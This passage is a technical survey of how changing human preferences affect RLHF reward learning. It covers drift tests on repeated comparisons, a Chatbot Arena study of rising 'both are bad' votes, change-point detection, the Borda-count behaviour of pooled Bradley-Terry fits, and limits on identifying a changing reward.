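Few developers will buy 385 labels on how to descale a kettle. They could spread the labels over many anchors and test the average shift, but then changes in opposite directions cancel. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, give a test that avoids this. If each pair has $k$ labels in each period, a pair whose win rate went from $p$ to $q$ adds $k(p-q)^2/2$ to the expected test statistic, whichever way it moved.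 To find out whether the total exceeds what noise would produce, the developer shuffles each pair's labels between the two periods at random, recomputes the statistic, and does this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a total as large as the real one, the periods differ. (The shuffling treats labels as independent, which is wrong if a handful of raters supplied most of them.)

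The test needs at least two labels per pair in each period. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with only one, no test can work without further assumptions about the preferences. For example, raters might be indifferent between the responses in every pair in 2025. In 2026 they might still be indifferent, or they might all firmly prefer the first response in a random half of the pairs and the second in the rest. With one label per pair, the labels would look like fair coin tosses in both cases. A dataset in which every comparison is new can therefore reveal drift only under an assumption such as the Bradley-Terry model, which links the pairs through shared rewards.

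Rastogi and colleagues also found that people's direct comparisons differ significantly from comparisons derived from their numerical ratings. A team that switches between these methods will get a positive result from this test even if the raters' preferences have not changed.

### The Chatbot Arena study

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two language models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names are hidden until after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, realised that these votes formed an accidental drift experiment. Many of the models were frozen, either because the vendor sold them as dated snapshots or because their weights were public, and visitors kept comparing the same pairs of frozen models for months.

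Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 such pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They estimated

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + x_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

where the left side is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The pair effect $\alpha_p$ absorbs how good the two models are, $x_i$ describes the prompt, and $\beta$ is the monthly change in verdicts on the same pair. A version with a separate effect for each calendar month traces the path of the change without assuming a straight line.

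The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The precision of this estimate depends partly on the regression model, because 92 per cent of the votes came from 2024 and few pairs lasted the whole period. But the rise also appears without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

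Voters' choices *between* the answers changed much less. When they picked a winner in 2024, the trend in the stronger model's share was 0.00 points a month, with a 95 per cent interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the whole year to August. "Both are bad" rose by about 14 points over the same months. A general rise in standards should produce this pattern, because a shift common to both answers cancels when someone compares them. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023, when it fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May level before settling 4 to 6 points below. That dip is weak evidence of drift because it is based on few votes and a small set of early models, but it is a reason to limit the claim of stability to 2024.

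#### Could something else have changed?

Visitors kept writing new prompts, and frozen models would look worse if those prompts got harder. Controlling for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points. Among easy, single-turn English prompts it was 1.30. The public log has no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. They calculated that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the trend. That number depends on an assumption about how much of the variation in votes a full description of the prompts could explain. Adding the recorded features raised the explained share of the variation within pairs to only 2 per cent. If a full description could explain 23 per cent, unrecorded features no more important than the recorded ones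 would be enough to explain the trend.

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay fixed, because the site or vendor can change a system prompt or a length limit. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed their strict test for stable answer length. Answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose weights are public, grew 5.9 per cent longer each month even after adjusting for prompt length and language, so either the set-up or the questions must have changed. On pairs from the eight stable models, "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month, which is probably a better estimate of the drift than the headline figure.

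To check for effects of the interface, Chen and colleagues used the public history of the site's code, which records 56 changes to the voting page. Jumps in the vote at the eleven largest changes averaged 1.6 points, the same as at dates without a change. Between changes, the trend was 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely they divided the time.

Votes from the same week also moved together, perhaps because of news or temporary changes to the site. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18, so the variance was roughly six or seven times as large. The earlier calculation of 385 labels assumes there are no such shared shocks. If a team collects all its anchor labels in one week per year, it can't tell whether a difference between years reflects a lasting change or just an unusual week, however many labels it buys.

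### Following the same rater

Researchers can rule out a change in the pool of raters by comparing the same person's judgments at different times, as Keswani and colleagues did. Among the 24,508 Arena voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared the same voter's votes on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68.

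Voters who joined later also judged the same frozen pair more harshly on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points per month. Experience on the site wouldn't explain this trend, since it appears in first votes, and a change in who was voting wouldn't by itself explain why individual voters also grew harsher over time.

The voter identifiers come from network addresses, which weakens both results somewhat. An office with one address can look like a single voter, and a returning voter who switches from home broadband to a phone can look like a newcomer. People who come back for months may also differ from those who vote once. These problems make it harder to separate old voters from new ones, but it is hard to see how they could produce a steady rise in both groups.

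Within-rater designs are cleaner and need fewer labels. Suppose 32 per cent of raters give a different answer the second time, as in the three-day retest, and the win rate shifts by ten points. Detecting the shift then takes about 250 people who each judge the pair twice, for a total of 500 labels, compared with 770 if different people judge it each time. But raters get tired, get better at the task, or remember their previous answer, and each of these can be mistaken for a change in preference.

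### Removing drift with frozen references

Of the 18 frozen models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad". Chen and colleagues tested whether they could remove it:

1. They set aside all the pairs that included one model, say GPT-4-0613.
2. From the remaining frozen pairs, they estimated how much harsher voters were in each month.
3. They subtracted those monthly effects from the verdicts on GPT-4-0613's own pairs.
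4. They estimated the trend that was left, and repeated the procedure for each of the other models.

The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, and a platform that keeps some frozen models in circulation can correct for it. Arena's frozen models still received new prompts every day. Chen and colleagues note that frozen responses to frozen prompts would be a stricter reference.

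The correction works whatever the cause, so we can learn little about the cause from its success. If all the prompts had become harder in some unrecorded way, subtracting the other pairs' monthly effects would remove that too. We also can't tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or read more closely. Chen and colleagues suspect that people grew used to better AI, which would make this induced drift. But average model quality on the site rose almost exactly in step with the calendar (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months could explain the change equally well. Seeing a strong model in the previous vote did not make people harsher in the next one, which counts against an immediate effect of exposure but not a slow one. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since.

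A developer may not want to remove the drift. If people now need more from a chatbot, the uncorrected rate is the better measure of whether they are satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both figures. They also suggest asking raters both which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable, to distinguish a change in standards from a change in ranking.

### Splitting the data by date

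Without repeated comparisons, a developer can check for drift by training one reward model on early labels and testing it on later ones, then training and testing another on a random split of the whole period. If the first model does worse than the second, preferences may have changed.

A predictor's accuracy may fall on later data even if preferences have not changed. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes data by the joint probability of inputs and labels, which factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$. Label drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label given the comparison, but accuracy on data split by date also depends on $P(X)$, the mix of comparisons. Suppose the two responses in a typical pair differ in reward by 0.8 early on and by 0.2 later, because the models have become more alike. Under the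 Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect predictor then drops from 69 to 55 per cent accuracy while every preference stays the same.

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) shows that this check can be erratic even in predicting clicks on advertisements, where there is far more data. It scores three models by the chance that they rank a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. At one cut-off date, a random split gave scores about 0.014 higher than a split by date. A separate error measure was about 5 per cent worse on the split by date, but adjusting for the overall click rate in each test set reduced that to under 2 per cent. At another cut-off date, the differences in ranking score were only −0.0002, 0.0008 and −0.0009. A developer who tried only one of these dates would therefore have reported either drift or almost none, depending on the date.

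A better way to detect drift is to keep the test set fixed. The developer trains one reward model on early labels and another on an equal number of late ones, then scores both on the same held-out late labels. Because the test labels are the same, both models have the same maximum possible accuracy. The second model has still seen more of the newer kinds of response, so the two training sets should match in topic and in which models wrote the responses. It is also better to repeat the comparison with several cut-off dates between early and late labels than to use only one.

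### Searching for the date of a change

The methods so far require the developer to choose the periods. A *change-point test* estimates the dates instead. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, assume that a Bradley-Terry model with fixed rewards holds for a while, then jumps to new rewards at an unknown moment. For any way of cutting the sequence into intervals, they fit a separate model to each interval and calculate

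$$\sum_{I} L(\hat\theta_I, I) + \gamma \times (\text{number of intervals})$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the fitted rewards $\hat\theta_I$ explain the choices in interval $I$. More cuts always improve the fit, so the objective adds a penalty $\gamma$ for each cut. An algorithm finds the division with the lowest total loss plus penalty without trying them all, and a second step adjusts the date of each cut. $\gamma$ is chosen by fitting on the odd-numbered comparisons and testing on the even-numbered ones.

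In simulations with 10 items and a jump every 500 comparisons, the method found the right number of jumps in all 100 trials and located them to within about nine comparisons on average. These jumps were drastic and included a complete reversal of the ranking. The theory implies that detecting a jump half as large requires four times as many comparisons on either side of it, and that the required number grows faster than the square of the number of items.

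Li and colleagues applied their method to 36 seasons of games between 24 American basketball teams. One of the change points they estimated was the 1998 season, when Michael Jordan had just retired from the Chicago Bulls. The Bulls went from first to last, and their chance of beating an average team fell from 72 to 24 per cent. Basketball suits the method because the same teams keep playing one another. In an RLHF dataset nearly every response is new, so a developer would have to treat the models that wrote the responses as the teams, or describe responses by measured features. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) extends change-point detection to data with such features.

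A positive result gives a date to investigate. If new instructions or a new vendor were introduced around then, that is the most likely explanation. A shift towards coding prompts would also produce a jump if some models are better at code than others. The method also misrepresents slow drift as a series of steps. Because the model uses only differences in reward, it would have failed to detect most of the change on Chatbot Arena in 2024, when standards rose but rankings stayed about the same.

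### Which datasets would allow these tests?

Each method depends on records that someone has to keep when the labels arrive:

| Method | What to record with each label |
|---|---|
| Repeated anchors | Date, identifier of the stored pair, version of the instructions and screen |
| Frozen models with monthly effects | Date, exact model versions, prompt or its features, version of the screen |
| Within-rater comparison | All of the above that apply, plus a lasting rater identifier |
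| Split by date | Date, prompt, source of each response |
| Change-point test | Order of the labels, identifiers for recurring items or measured features |

The Arena log that Chen and colleagues used comes closest among public datasets. It has timestamps, model names, hashed voter identifiers and prompt tags for 1.8 million votes, but no text. A smaller release, Chatbot Arena Conversations, includes the text and lets researchers put each user's comparisons in order, but it contains few regular voters. *PerSPL* (2026) used it to study personal preferences and, after removing ties and holding out a fifth of the comparisons, had only 38 people with at least 25 comparisons left for training, far too few for the within-rater test above. Anthropic's widely used comparisons from 2022 are even less suitable because each entry contains only a chosen and a rejected transcript, with no date or rater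 identifier.

According to Chen and colleagues, nobody had previously tested whether the people judging AI models change. Their study covers monthly effects on frozen models and within-voter comparisons. Researchers have so far tested the two-sample and change-point methods mainly on sport, sushi preferences and simulated data. Past versions of the instructions are the hardest records to find. Chen and colleagues could reconstruct the Arena page because its code is public, but for paid labelling, usually only the developer and the vendor have the old instructions.

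## What does a fixed reward estimate converge to when preferences change?

A developer whose labels have no dates, or who ignores the dates, fits one reward function to the whole dataset. If preferences changed while the labels were being collected, the estimate still converges to a single reward function as the dataset grows. That function generally matches neither people's current preferences nor the average of their preferences over the period.

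### One pair of responses

Take the two answers about descaling a kettle. Suppose the short answer's reward is 2 points above the long one's for the first 70 per cent of labels, and 2 points below it for the remaining 30 per cent. The short answer then wins with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ in the first period and $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$ in the second. Its win rate in the pooled data is

$$\bar p = 0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.119 = 0.652$$

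The reward model fits a single gap $d$ to all these labels. Its average loss is $-\bar p \log\sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\log\sigma(-d)$, which has slope $\sigma(d) - \bar p$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(d) = \bar p = 0.652$, which gives $d = \ln(0.652/0.348) = 0.63$.

The average gap, weighted by the number of labels, is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$. The current gap, which Son and colleagues take as the target, is −2. The pooled estimate is a little below the average and has the wrong sign for today's users, who choose the short answer only 12 per cent of the time. With the RLHF penalty $\beta$ at 0.1 again, ideal training on the pooled estimate would multiply the odds of the short answer by more than 500.

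The fitted gap differs from the average gap because the fit averages probabilities, and the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Doubling a gap from 2 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98, so a very strong preference affects the fit only slightly more than a fairly strong one. The fitted gap can therefore have the opposite sign to the average gap. If the short answer leads by 1 point for the first 70 per cent of labels and trails by 4 for the rest, the average gap is −0.5, but the short answer still wins 51.7 per cent of the pooled comparisons and the fitted gap is +0.07.

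The curve is almost straight near zero, where $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging rewards. With gaps of +0.2 and −0.2 in the same 70:30 shares, the average gap and the fitted gap are both 0.08. Pooling estimates the average gap well here, but the current gap is −0.2.

### Many pairs at once

Let $w_t$ be the share of labels from period $t$ and $r_t$ the reward function in that period. For any prompt and pair of responses, the pooled data reveal the mixture

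$$\bar p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_t w_t\, \sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)\big)$$

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a result about the Bradley-Terry loss that holds for any such choice probabilities. Apart from a constant, minimising the loss means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar p \log\frac{\bar p}{q_r} + (1-\bar p)\log\frac{1-\bar p}{1-q_r}\right], \qquad q_r = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

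The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual choice probability $\bar p$ and the probability $q_r$ that the reward function predicts. The average runs over the pairs in the dataset, so frequently compared pairs count for more. The pooled fit therefore converges to the reward function whose predicted probabilities are closest, in this sense, to the time-mixture. Giving old labels less weight changes the $w_t$, but the result is still a fit to a mixture. (Lecture notes from Stanford derive the general version, in which maximum likelihood under a wrong model finds the closest distribution that the model allows, and refer to work by Halbert White from 1982 for the exact conditions.)

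The fit can match the mixture exactly for one pair but may be unable to for more than one, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. One reason is that averaged preferences can be intransitive even when each individual's are transitive (*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, 2025).

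The same can happen to one person over time. Suppose three responses have rewards A = 4, B = 2, C = 0 in the first period; A = 0, B = 4, C = 2 in the second; and A = 2, B = 0, C = 4 in the third, with equal numbers of labels from each period. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 59 per cent of the time. No reward function can reproduce a cycle, so the fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that, for small gaps, the fit discards all such cyclic patterns and reduces to a weighted least-squares fit to the log odds of people's choices, with weights that depend on how often the developer sampled each pair.

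### Why more labels don't help

In the kettle example, a developer who assumes fixed preferences would calculate a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}$ for the fitted gap. The resulting 95 per cent intervals shrink as follows:

| Labels | Interval around the fitted gap of 0.63 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 to 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.62 to 0.64 |

The interval from a hundred labels contains the average gap of 0.8, but the interval from a thousand excludes it, and none of the intervals comes near the current gap of −2. The calculation measures how much the estimate would vary if the developer drew another dataset from the same mixture of periods. It can't measure how far that mixture is from today's preferences, because every extra label from the same mixture brings the same error.

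Pukdee and colleagues tested the many-pair version on synthetic data by training reward networks on choices that no Bradley-Terry model could reproduce. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 labels, the typical error relative to the closest Bradley-Terry reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points in a matching dataset that did follow a Bradley-Terry model. The networks were converging on the closest Bradley-Terry reward, but more data would not remove the mismatch between that reward and the simulated choices.

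The calculated intervals can be too narrow even for the mixture, because labels may be correlated, as the votes on Chatbot Arena were. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a hypothetical case with 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, each giving one label. If the correlation within a cluster is 0.1, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

### A winner that was never a favourite

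With three responses, pooling the labels can give the highest estimated reward to a response that nobody ever liked best. Let A be the short kettle answer, B the page with headings, and C a single long paragraph. In the first half of the labels, the rewards are A = 3, C = 2, B = 0. In the second half, they are B = 3, C = 2, A = 0. C has the highest average reward, at 2, while A and B average 1.5.

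| Comparison | First period | Second period | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C preferred to A | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.575 |
| C preferred to B | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.575 |
| A preferred to B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.500 |

C narrowly loses to the favourite in each period but easily beats the other response, so it wins both of its pooled comparisons. The fit gives A and B equal rewards and puts C above them by $\ln(0.575/0.425) = 0.30$. The average reward also puts C first, but by 0.5 points (2 against 1.5).

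The fitted reward reproduces all three pooled win rates exactly. People with a fixed, slight preference for C over the other two would have produced the same win rates. A good fit to pooled data is therefore no evidence that preferences stayed the same.

### The Borda count

C's victory is an instance of a general theorem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, and they also mention the day or month of the comparison. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit which ignores hidden context ranks options by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options:

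$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b \bar p(a \succ b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of options, and the sum includes a comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as one half. When the loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to every option's reward $\hat r(a)$ is zero. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, this means

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b \bar p(a \succ b)$$

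The fit matches each option's total number of wins, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side rises whenever $\hat r(a)$ rises, so the option with the larger total must have the larger reward. This argument holds for any hidden variable. If the hidden variable is time, $\bar p$ is the time-mixture, and the fitted reward ranks responses by how often they won over the whole collection period.

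The theorem assumes that the dataset is large enough for win rates to match their probabilities, that the reward model can assign any reward to each option, and that pairs are drawn uniformly. For time to act as a single hidden variable, every pair must also have the same shares of old and new labels. This condition fails when labels for different pairs come from different times, as they do in successive rounds of RLHF.

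Shirali and colleagues extend the result to responses drawn independently from any distribution. The ranking then follows each response's win rate against a random draw from that distribution, so it can depend on which other responses the developer included. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user give three responses rewards of 6, 1, 4 and 3, 9, 4. Raising the third response's share of the draws from 2 to 4 per cent moves the first response above the second, even with unlimited data. Such a small change matters because the first two are almost tied in the pooled win rates. But if the two types were an earlier and a later period, the second response would now be 6 points ahead of the first, and their pooled ranking would still depend on how often people had seen the third response, which is not the best in either period.

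Siththaranjan and colleagues also show the effect of mixing criteria when training language-model reward models. They trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. A developer who changed the raters' instructions from one criterion to the other halfway through data collection, without recording the change, would have the same kind of dataset.

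### Is the mixture a fair compromise?

One defence of pooling is that a reward model that reflects preferences from every period is fairer than one that reflects only the latest. This is reasonable if some users still have the old preferences. Suppose half of today's users have the first period's rewards in the three-answer example and half have the second's, and the chatbot has no data that distinguishes them. Answer C gives everyone 2 points, whereas A or B would give half of them 3 and the other half nothing. The same reasoning applies if preferences alternate between weekdays and weekends and the system has no data on which day it is.

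If the change was permanent, all of today's users would get 3 points from B. C would give each of them one point less to accommodate a preference that nobody holds any more. The two-answer example has no middle option, and the pooled estimate assigns the higher reward to the answer that most people now reject.

The weights are also hard to defend, because the 70 and 30 per cent are shares of labels, which depend on budgets and vendors' schedules. If the developer had bought half as many labels in the first period, the fitted gap would have been 0.12 instead of 0.63, without any change in what anyone wanted.

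Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, pooling ranks response A above response B if A had the higher reward in every period. A then also did better than B against every other response, so its Borda count is higher. This can fail when the reward model is too simple to give every response its own reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a linear reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can rank B above A even when every voter prefers A.

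Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend this to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded weights. In one of their constructions, two voters, the first with two thirds of the votes, disagree about every pair except one, and the fit gets that pair wrong. Data from two periods, each with one voter's preferences, would produce the same result. Disagreement on the other pairs keeps the rewards from growing large, and within that limited range the fit favours comparisons that are more frequent or involve bigger differences. These are constructed cases, and the proofs don't show how often a large reward model would make such an error. For linear models, Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fit respects unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal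 lengths. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different fitting algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit at least ranks responses by their average reward if each response's deviations from its own average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution. Random fluctuations in mood might roughly meet these conditions. A general shift in preference towards longer answers would not, because it raises the rewards of long responses and lowers those of short ones at the same time.

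Outside such cases, a reward fitted to the pooled comparisons can rank options wrongly by both their average reward and their current reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three lengths of summary and three types of user, which can also be read as three equal periods. In the first period, people mildly prefer medium summaries (medium 1, others 0). In the second they strongly prefer long ones (long 4, medium 1, short 0), and in the third, the present, they strongly prefer short ones (short 4, medium 1, long 0). Medium has the lowest average reward and is currently 3 points behind short. Yet it wins 50.3 per cent of its pooled comparisons with each of the others, so the fit ranks it first. Its fitted lead is only 0.013, which would barely move a model towards medium summaries. The larger error is that the fit treats the three lengths as practically equal, though current users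 care a great deal about length.

A similar reversal appears in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about electric cars, where the Borda count and the estimated average reward rank different answers first. The question was chosen as an illustration, so it shows that real opinions can produce the problem but gives little evidence of how common it is.

No algorithm can always recover the average reward from undated labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the context (here the date) is hidden, even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank options by average reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical user" and calculates how badly real users can fare when a model serves that user. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 with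 probability $\sigma(5)$, or 99.3 per cent. With one comparison per user, every method achieves at most about 40 per cent of the best possible average utility in its worst case. Standard RLHF's worst case is lower still, and its shortfall has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

Extra information can remove this obstacle. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using labellers' response times, which carry information about how strong their preferences are. If preferences drift, this would yield the average over the collection period, which may still be far from what people want now. If the labels are dated, a developer can estimate each period's reward separately and choose how to weight the periods. Pooling can still be better when labels are scarce and the change is small, because it can reduce statistical error,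 but this doesn't justify giving weight to past preferences for their own sake.

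## Can a changing reward be identified from behaviour at all?

If labels are dated, a developer can fit a separate reward function to each period. More labels help estimate each period's choice probabilities more precisely, but several reward functions may predict the same probabilities. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would rule out every alternative. Few reward functions are fully identifiable even when preferences stay fixed, and more alternatives fit the data when preferences can change.

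### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a driver's discount factor is 0.9, so a point on the next step is worth 0.9 now. Suppose we then add 9 points to her reward for arriving at a certain café, subtract 10 for leaving it, and subtract 1 for each step she waits there. If she leaves on the step after she arrives, the 10-point loss is worth 9 points at arrival and cancels the bonus. If she waits first, the discounted penalties for waiting and leaving still add up to 9. No route becomes better or worse, so she drives as before. An observer can't tell from her driving whether arriving at the café is worth 9 points to her or nothing.

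This is an example of *potential shaping*. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$ and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along any route from a starting state $s_0$, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every route. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.

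In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that two reward functions produce the same choices in a Boltzmann-rational person exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average, or by both. Magnac and Thesmar proved a similar result for economists' models in 2002, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). If the observer doesn't know how random the person's choices are, the choices don't determine the scale of the reward either, because doubling both every reward and the noise parameter $\lambda$ leaves the choices unchanged.

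Often it doesn't matter which candidate reward function is right, because they all lead to the same routes. It starts to matter when the world changes. Suppose a shortcut is clear half the time and jammed half the time. A driver who gains 4 points on a clear road and loses 2 in a jam averages 1 point, the same as a driver who gains 1 point either way, so both take the shortcut equally often. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 90 per cent, the first driver's average falls to −1.4 and the second's stays at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds of an action's outcomes change, earlier behaviour puts no limit on what its average reward might now be. A learned reward function can therefore lead to bad recommendations after such a change, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

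### Adding dates to comparisons

Comparisons can reveal more about a reward than behaviour does. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen, provided that a person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and she can compare any two stretches of behaviour. Comparisons with an empty stretch, whose total reward is zero by definition, fix the reward's absolute level.

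RLHF raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, and neither response has a known reward. Any constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore cancels out of the comparisons, just as a rater's rising standards do. This leaves one unknown constant per prompt if preferences are fixed, and one per prompt in each period if they change.

Suppose the short kettle answer leads by 0.8 in 2025, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, and trails by 0.8 in 2026. Different changes in reward could produce the same labels. The short answer's reward may have fallen to −0.4 while the long one's stayed at 0.4, or the long answer's reward may have risen to 2.0 while the short one's stayed at 1.2. In the first case the better answer is now worth 0.4 to users, down from 1.2, and in the second it is worth 2.0.

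This doesn't affect which responses RLHF favours, because adding a constant to the reward for every response to a prompt leaves the best model unchanged. But a developer who refits the reward model each year can't conclude from a higher average score that users are better served. To conclude that, the developer needs an option whose worth has stayed the same, or a separate judgment of whether an answer is acceptable, like the "both are bad" votes that revealed rising standards on Chatbot Arena.

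The size of a preference is also uncertain. Skalse and colleagues point out that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, because error-free comparisons would reveal only which option is better, not by how much. If the short answer's win rate falls from 69 to 60 per cent, the fitted gap falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Either people care half as much about the difference, or they choose with twice as much randomness. The labels fit both explanations equally well if the gaps for all pairs halve, but if only the gaps between long and short answers shrink, a general increase in randomness can't be the whole explanation.

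### Limiting how the reward can change

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study behaviour under a reward function that can change at every step. They start from a known result that describes every reward function consistent with a person's choice probabilities $\pi_t(a \mid s)$:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

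Here $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ from step $t$ onwards, and the observer can choose it freely. The test grid has 25 squares and 50 steps, which leaves 1,250 free numbers. There would be only 25 if the reward didn't change and there were no final step.

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the reward changed. A person with fixed preferences may act differently as a task nears its end, because there is less time left to benefit from an investment.

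Shehab and colleagues choose among the candidates by looking for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm starts at the last step and extends a single reward function backwards for as long as it can explain the choices, then starts another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. If the behavioural model is right, the data can therefore establish a minimum number of changes, but they can't rule out more.

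The method needs a lot of data. In simulations with five switches and ten different sets of rewards, the algorithm found all five switches when it had the exact choice probabilities. It reported an average of 1.1 switches from 200,000 recordings, 3.5 from a million, and all five from eight million. It never reported too many, because a history with fewer switches still fits when the estimates are uncertain. Finding few changes in a small dataset is therefore poor evidence that preferences were stable.

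Shehab and colleagues also try assuming that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features. Their simulated agent was rewarded for getting home and finding water, with weights that drifted over time. The method recovered both features. The rewards it learned from the agent's exact choice probabilities also transferred well to a grid with added walls, where they predicted the agent's routes almost as well as the true rewards did (a log-likelihood of −1.252 against −1.250, where higher is better). A method that assumed one fixed reward scored −1.324.

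For chatbot labels, the equivalent assumption is that people keep judging responses on the same qualities, such as accuracy, length and warmth, but weigh them differently over time. This seems reasonable over a year or two. The developer can estimate the weight of a quality only if the responses in a pair differ in it. If every pair in 2026 contains two equally accurate answers, that year's labels can't show how much accuracy matters. These assumptions select one history of preferences from the many that fit the labels, but the labels can't confirm that it is the right one. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), which studies resource allocation decisions, notes that there has been little systematic study of how to recover changing preferences under explicit identifiability conditions.

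### What a learner gives away

Giles and Chan found in their grid-world simulation that inference can fail badly when an observer treats a person who is still learning as stationary. They also found that a learner can reveal more than an expert, as long as the observer knows the learner is still learning.

In the simplest example, a person chooses between two actions. Action A produces an apple and B a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. Suppose the swap happens half the time. An expert who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. Now suppose a learner who doesn't know this tries A and gets an apple. She will probably choose A again if she likes apples, or try B if she wanted a banana.

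Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1. The learner expects 0 from each action at first, then takes her latest result from an action as her estimate of its value. With a noise parameter of 1, she repeats A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ if she likes apples and 0.27 if she likes bananas. Seeing her repeat it once multiplies the odds that she likes apples by 2.7.

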